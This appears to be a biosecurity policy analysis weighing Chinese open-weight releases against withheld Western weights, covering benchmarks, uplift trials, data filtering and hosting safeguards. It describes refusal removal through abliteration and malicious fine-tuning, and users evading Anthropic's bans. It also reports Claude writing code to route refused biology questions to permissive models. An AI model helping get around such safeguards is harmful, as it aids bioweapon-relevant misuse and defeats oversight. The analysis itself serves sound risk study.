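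A test of AI agents by the research organisation RAND included DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, calls the open-weight models' strong performance one of the more surprising findings. But a low score in such a test may reflect the test's rules more than the model's ability in biology. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, and RAND's researchers did not try to jailbreak them, so their real ability remained unclear. The Grok models did badly because they often got stuck on misunderstandings that a person could have quickly cleared up, such as which type of processor the user would accept.

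### How to date the lag

Saying that an open-weight model lags closed models by "a few months" means little without naming the older closed model it matched. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of 187 days, or about six months.

In hacking, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so the lag is about four months. CAISI thus found two different lags for the same model, and only the tests differed. It didn't publish an equivalent match for biology.

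SaferAI's figure is roughly consistent with both of these, partly because "a few months" is vague. It may also rest on a different comparison. SaferAI's reported result is about the models that GLM-5.2 was behind, while CAISI's is about the ones it had caught up with. A model can be well behind the newest American models and still match one released four months earlier.

The most precise published range for how far Chinese models trail closed ones comes from Britain's AISI, and it covers only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Chinese developers have worked hard on coding, and the same training improved GLM-5.3's attacks on software more than Z.ai expected. Nobody has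 shown that it similarly improves a model's advice about a failed experiment, so AISI's range can't be used as an estimate for biology.

Even within biology, how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the test. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Shanghai AI Lab used dates from 28 May 2025. On ProtocolQA, it beat every American model in the report, so it had no lag. On BioLP-Bench, it scored 20.9%, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 February scored 30.3%. R1 therefore lagged by more than three months on that test, though how much more is unknown.

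The best Chinese open-weight models of mid-2026 were probably months rather than years behind in biology. No published evidence supports a more exact estimate, and the six-month figure is for general capability.

Even with a six-month lag, Chinese models may outperform experts at some biology tasks. According to AISI, leading models released up to October 2025 do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model released two months later. If GLM-5.2 is as strong in biology as in other areas, anyone can now download a model that gives better-than-expert answers to such questions. That assumption is uncertain, but a published score for GLM-5.2 on a hard troubleshooting test would largely settle it.

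### What benchmark scores imply for laboratory work

Benchmarks don't test several things a person would need to make a pathogen with a model's help: materials, equipment, manual skill, knowledge of what to ask, and the ability to notice when the model's answer is wrong.

Early evidence suggested a wide gap between how well models answered test questions and how much they helped people. Shanghai AI Lab points out that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions correctly, about as well as the human experts or better. Yet in earlier studies, people using a range of models did not do significantly better than a control group that had only the internet.

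The most direct test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, in which novices worked with or without help from language models. The help made no statistically significant difference to the trial's primary outcome.

The null result is good evidence that a high biology score doesn't mean a chatbot can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The models may still have helped a little, because when most beginners fail at a hard task with or without help, a trial needs a great many of them to detect a modest benefit. The result is also compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models help novices write feasible protocols, since writing a sound plan is easier than carrying it out.

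The trial's age is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, about the same generation that Shanghai AI Lab tested. CAISI estimates that the weights Z.ai published in June 2026 match a model from the end of 2025, and Z.ai and Moonshot have since published stronger ones. The null result therefore applies to weaker models than the ones people can now download. Neither that result nor a year of better benchmark scores shows whether a trial of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would also find no effect.

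In a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Zhang and colleagues wrote that models did increasingly well on biology benchmarks but "it remains unclear whether they uplift novice users". This uncertainty prompted their study, which covered tasks that people can do on a computer. Even a large benefit on those tasks would not show whether models also help with laboratory work.

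There is no known uplift study of a Chinese model. A Chinese model plausibly gives similar help to an American one with similar abilities, which would make the lack of studies less important. But Chinese models were weak at open-ended troubleshooting in 2025, which is a reason not to assume this. A model that picks the right remedy from a list but misses an error that nobody has pointed out might help a novice considerably less than one would expect from its average score.

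It also matters which people are studied. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence, and people with the motive for an attack rarely also have the expertise and resources, though AI could narrow that gap. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio sees a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces oneself.

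The most worrying user may be someone with a biology degree and access to a university laboratory, rather than a complete beginner. Such a person could already do the manual work and judge whether an answer made sense, and might need help with only one or two steps. The experts Shanghai AI Lab cites expect good troubleshooting advice to give significant uplift to skilled individuals and small groups as well as to novices. A null result in a trial that recruits only beginners wouldn't rule out uplift for skilled users.

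These tests also don't cover everything a downloaded model could do. Shanghai AI Lab left out language models that operate specialised biological software, as well as AI models built for biology, because it had no standard tests for them. Hindustan Times notes that in biology, unlike in general AI, a fairly small model can produce striking results if trained on the right data. An open-weight chatbot that is mediocre at answering questions might still be useful for running these biological tools, and its BioLP-Bench score would not reflect that ability.

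## Whether a Chinese release is as dangerous as withheld Western weights would be

The claim that a Chinese open-weight release is as dangerous as a release of withheld Western weights would be needs three premises:

1. The Chinese model is as capable in biology as the Western one.
2. Users can remove the refusals from either model once they have its weights.
3. The two models cost about the same to run and alter.

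If all three are true, somebody planning an attack would gain about as much from the Chinese release as from a release of the Western weights. The Western release is hypothetical, since Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weights of their best models. How a Chinese download compares with a filtered American chat service is a separate question.

### What American companies say about their own models

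Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. In the model's system card, Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so CB-1 no longer distinguishes its most powerful models from its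 others.

OpenAI's High threshold is similar to CB-1. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. Both companies apply these labels partly as a precaution, so a label doesn't prove that a model has helped anyone make a weapon.

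None of the Chinese disclosures covered earlier places a model on a comparable scale. Tencent's unscored claim that Hy4 could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments comes closest, because it seems to imply that the model falls short of CB-1. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines are a scale of sorts, but the lab applied them to other companies' models from 2025.

The remaining evidence is about general ability. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Moonshot's own benchmarks generally put Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American. If Chinese models are as good at biology as at other things, the best of them may have reached the level at which American companies began to worry that their models could help novices make biological weapons. That assumption is doubtful,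 because the Chinese models of 2025 were weak at finding errors in experiments without being prompted.

Chinese open-weight models are less likely to match the newest American models at helping experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were clearly well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. A lag of a few months could therefore matter little to a novice who wants help with a known weapon, but a good deal to a trained virologist who wants to make something new.

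### Refusals can be removed from any published weights

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". CBS News searched Hugging Face for that term and found more than 8,000 models. Someone who wants a model without refusals may therefore not need to know how to make one.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers could consistently undo them within a few hundred steps of further training. A step is one small adjustment to the weights, and training a large model from scratch takes far more of them.

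Safety training can also be undone in American open-weight models. OpenAI used its latest safety methods to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to refuse dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then gave the model some extra training that rewarded it for complying. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it still answered difficult science questions about as well as before.

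The fair comparison is therefore between two models that both answer harmful requests. The large differences in refusal rates that CAISI found between GLM-5.2 and American services provide very little evidence of what would happen if the American companies published their weights. Weak refusals make a model easier for an impulsive or unskilled user to misuse, because that user does not have to look for an altered copy. But a person prepared to spend months on a biological attack is unlikely to give up because they have to find one.

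### Filtering the training data could make a lasting difference

Once a model's refusals have been removed, the danger depends on the knowledge it contains. A developer can limit that knowledge by removing hazardous biology from the training data, and *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this approach. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full training data and others on a filtered version.

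The filter had up to two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set had too few of these terms to need further review.
2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which ones were really about hazardous subjects.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the software had flagged. The two-stage version kept more of the harmless science. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is a weak reason to leave it out.

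The researchers tested the models on dual-use biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. In the hardest format, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million more tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, but the models remained resistant. This was more than ten times as much tampering as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated the added safeguards.

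O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The dataset they used for the attack is fairly harmless, yet it and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, helped with this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the relevant text. An attacker with a search tool might do the same, although he would be relying on information he could have found and read himself.

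The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the researchers did not train them as chatbots. The study tested their factual knowledge but did not test whether filtering removes the ability to troubleshoot an experiment. That skill may depend more on general reasoning and on ordinary biology that no sensible developer would filter out.

Other evidence on filtering is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model that has seen half of the relevant papers may still learn most of what they contain. But it means that a developer's statement that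 it "filtered" or "reduced" biological data is of little use without a test of the effect.

Filtering may also be easier to undo in specialised models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out those of viruses that infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that another team later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability in one of the areas the filter was meant to protect. That team could get the missing data, but an attacker trying to restore a chatbot's practical knowledge might struggle to collect the right documents.

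A Chinese release could be more or less dangerous than a Western one of equal general ability, depending on which developer filtered out harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have mentioned such filtering but have not given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The filtering that Moonshot and Tencent announced in 2026 concerned hacking. A Western company would therefore have to show its filter worked before it could claim its weights were safer.

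There is also a commercial reason to think the most powerful withheld models know dangerous biology. Anthropic wants its models to be useful to scientists and thinks the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to trusted users. It can offer them only if the model has those abilities or can look up what it needs. Publishing the weights of such a model would give everyone the abilities Anthropic now reserves for people it has vetted.

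### How OpenAI tested the worst that its open model could do

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how much an attacker could do with the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether a malicious person could train the model further until it reached the High threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

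Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played the attacker using OpenAI's training methods, a process they call "malicious fine-tuning". They removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web, and gave it biology questions and practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

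They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These are the results of the four main biology tests:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to find in writing) | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
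| ProtocolQA, without multiple-choice answers | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench, based on unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web search. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

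OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach its High capability threshold. It also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what people could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, and the Chinese disclosures lack this kind of test. Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it search the web, which may be the most useful finding for judging other releases. An attacker might therefore get much of the benefit without spending millions or collecting expert biology questions.

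However, Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model, not the Chinese ones, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what the Chinese models could do in the worst case. The true gap was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little. The Chinese models were also probably more dangerous than their scores showed.

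The choice of tests also mattered, because a release can add little in one part of biology and more in another. OpenAI's biology tests concentrated on knowledge and laboratory work. In the protein-design test that Quan and colleagues published in 2026, gpt-oss-120b produced plausible toxic proteins more often than any of the Chinese models.

### Why the baseline has moved

OpenAI asked how much gpt-oss would add to what the Chinese models of mid-2025 could already do. The same study at the end of 2026 would have to compare a new release with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, whose weights are all public. A new American open model at the level of gpt-oss would probably add almost nothing to them, and even a much more capable one might now add little enough to pass the same test.

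That doesn't make such a release safe. In 2025, OpenAI could also point out that even the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below the High level. The stronger Chinese models may now have reached that level, and nobody has published a test that would show whether they have. If they have, a company could truthfully say that its release adds little to what is available while releasing a model that could help a novice create a biological threat.

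Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk could take open models to high or critical levels, so they recommend considering absolute as well as added risk. That advice applies equally to Moonshot, whose stated limit on hacking ability is based only on added risk.

In the equal-danger argument, "dangerous" can mean how much a model helps an attacker or how much its release adds to the help already available. Two identical models are equally dangerous in the first sense but not in the second, because once one is published, the other gives attackers almost nothing new. If Chinese developers are usually first to publish at each new level of ability, their releases increase the danger more than later American releases of equal ability.

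### What it costs to run the weights

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up four bits of memory, which is a fairly compressed form, the weights alone need:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A data-centre graphics processor might have 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them to hold the weights alone. The model also needs memory for the conversation. Very few people have this equipment at home, and altering the model requires even more of it.

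A Western model the same size as K3 would need the same amount of memory. Companies that withhold a model's weights usually keep its size secret too, so outsiders can't tell whether the best American models would be cheaper or more expensive to run than K3. There is no obvious reason why one country's weights would be systematically harder to use than another's.

The hardware is also less of an obstacle than it appears from the calculation, because people can rent it. Someone who rents bare servers and installs an altered copy of the model has more privacy than someone who uses a host's ready-made copy, although the cloud company may still know who is paying.

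Only one skilled person has to remove a large model's refusals. If that person publishes the modified model, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run it. Training a model further in biology costs more than removing its refusals, but people can share the resulting model too.

Smaller models need less hardware. By the same calculation, the weights of a 35-billion-parameter model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. It is less capable than K3, but Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. The size of the largest models therefore hinders poorly funded attackers for now, but probably not permanently.

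### How much protection a hosted service gives

American companies currently offer their best models only as hosted services, so it matters how well hosting prevents misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. All of these people were evading Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, and the company banned accounts in response. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of their countries and institutions.

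One case shows the benefit of hosting most clearly. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with tasks such as data analysis and study design.

Another case shows how determined users can get around a ban. A platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. In May, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus, and the company investigated. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location. It also informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was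 back within days.

The operator also modified the platform to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't identify those models as Chinese or open-weight, but the case illustrates that one company's filters protect against a user only if he can't get equally good help elsewhere.

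Filters also missed or deliberately allowed some of the work. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filter did not block it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help someone trying to make one stronger. Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

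Hosting therefore didn't reliably keep these users out, but it let Anthropic find them, restrict some to weaker models and warn others. Anthropic couldn't have done any of this if the bird flu researcher had downloaded a model. It seems likely that freely available Chinese weights are now better at biology than Sonnet 4. If so, restricting such a user to Anthropic's weakest models no longer achieves much.

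The report also contains weak evidence against equal capability, because these users went to considerable trouble to reach Claude when they could have downloaded a Chinese model. They may have thought Claude was better, or just found it more convenient. The known cases come only from people who chose Claude, because nobody can compile a similar report on people who use downloaded weights in private.

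Readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what the users were doing. But the company describes its failures in some detail, which makes its account more credible than a list of successful bans would be.

### Where the argument holds, and for how long

The premise about refusals is the strongest of the three. It applies to any model whose weights are public, and there is no sign that better refusal training will change this soon. The premise about costs is roughly right for models of similar size. The argument therefore depends mostly on how capable the models are in biology, including whether their developers filtered the training data effectively.

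The argument is fairly persuasive for American models released up to the end of 2025. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-5.2 now, they would probably add little risk beyond that already posed by GLM-5.2 and the stronger Chinese models released since. This assumes that the models are as evenly matched in biology as in general ability, which nobody has publicly confirmed. Withholding these older weights may still have some value if the American models turn out to be better at troubleshooting.

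The argument is unproven for Mythos 5 and its successors, and probably wrong for now. Releasing those weights would be more dangerous than any Chinese release to date if Anthropic's assessment is right and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. The difference would matter most for skilled people with money and a laboratory. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to remain limited by their expertise and practical skills, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use a model's output.

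This could change quickly. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 gives a general lag of about six months. If the same lag applied to Mythos 5, a Chinese developer would have an equally capable open model around the end of 2026. This projection is rough because it relies on one pair of models, and the lag in biology may be different.

It also assumes that Chinese companies keep publishing their best weights. If others follow Alibaba and Z.ai in holding back their newest flagships, the best downloadable models could fall further behind the best American ones even while Chinese developers catch up. Withheld weights, both Western and Chinese, would then stay more dangerous to release for longer.
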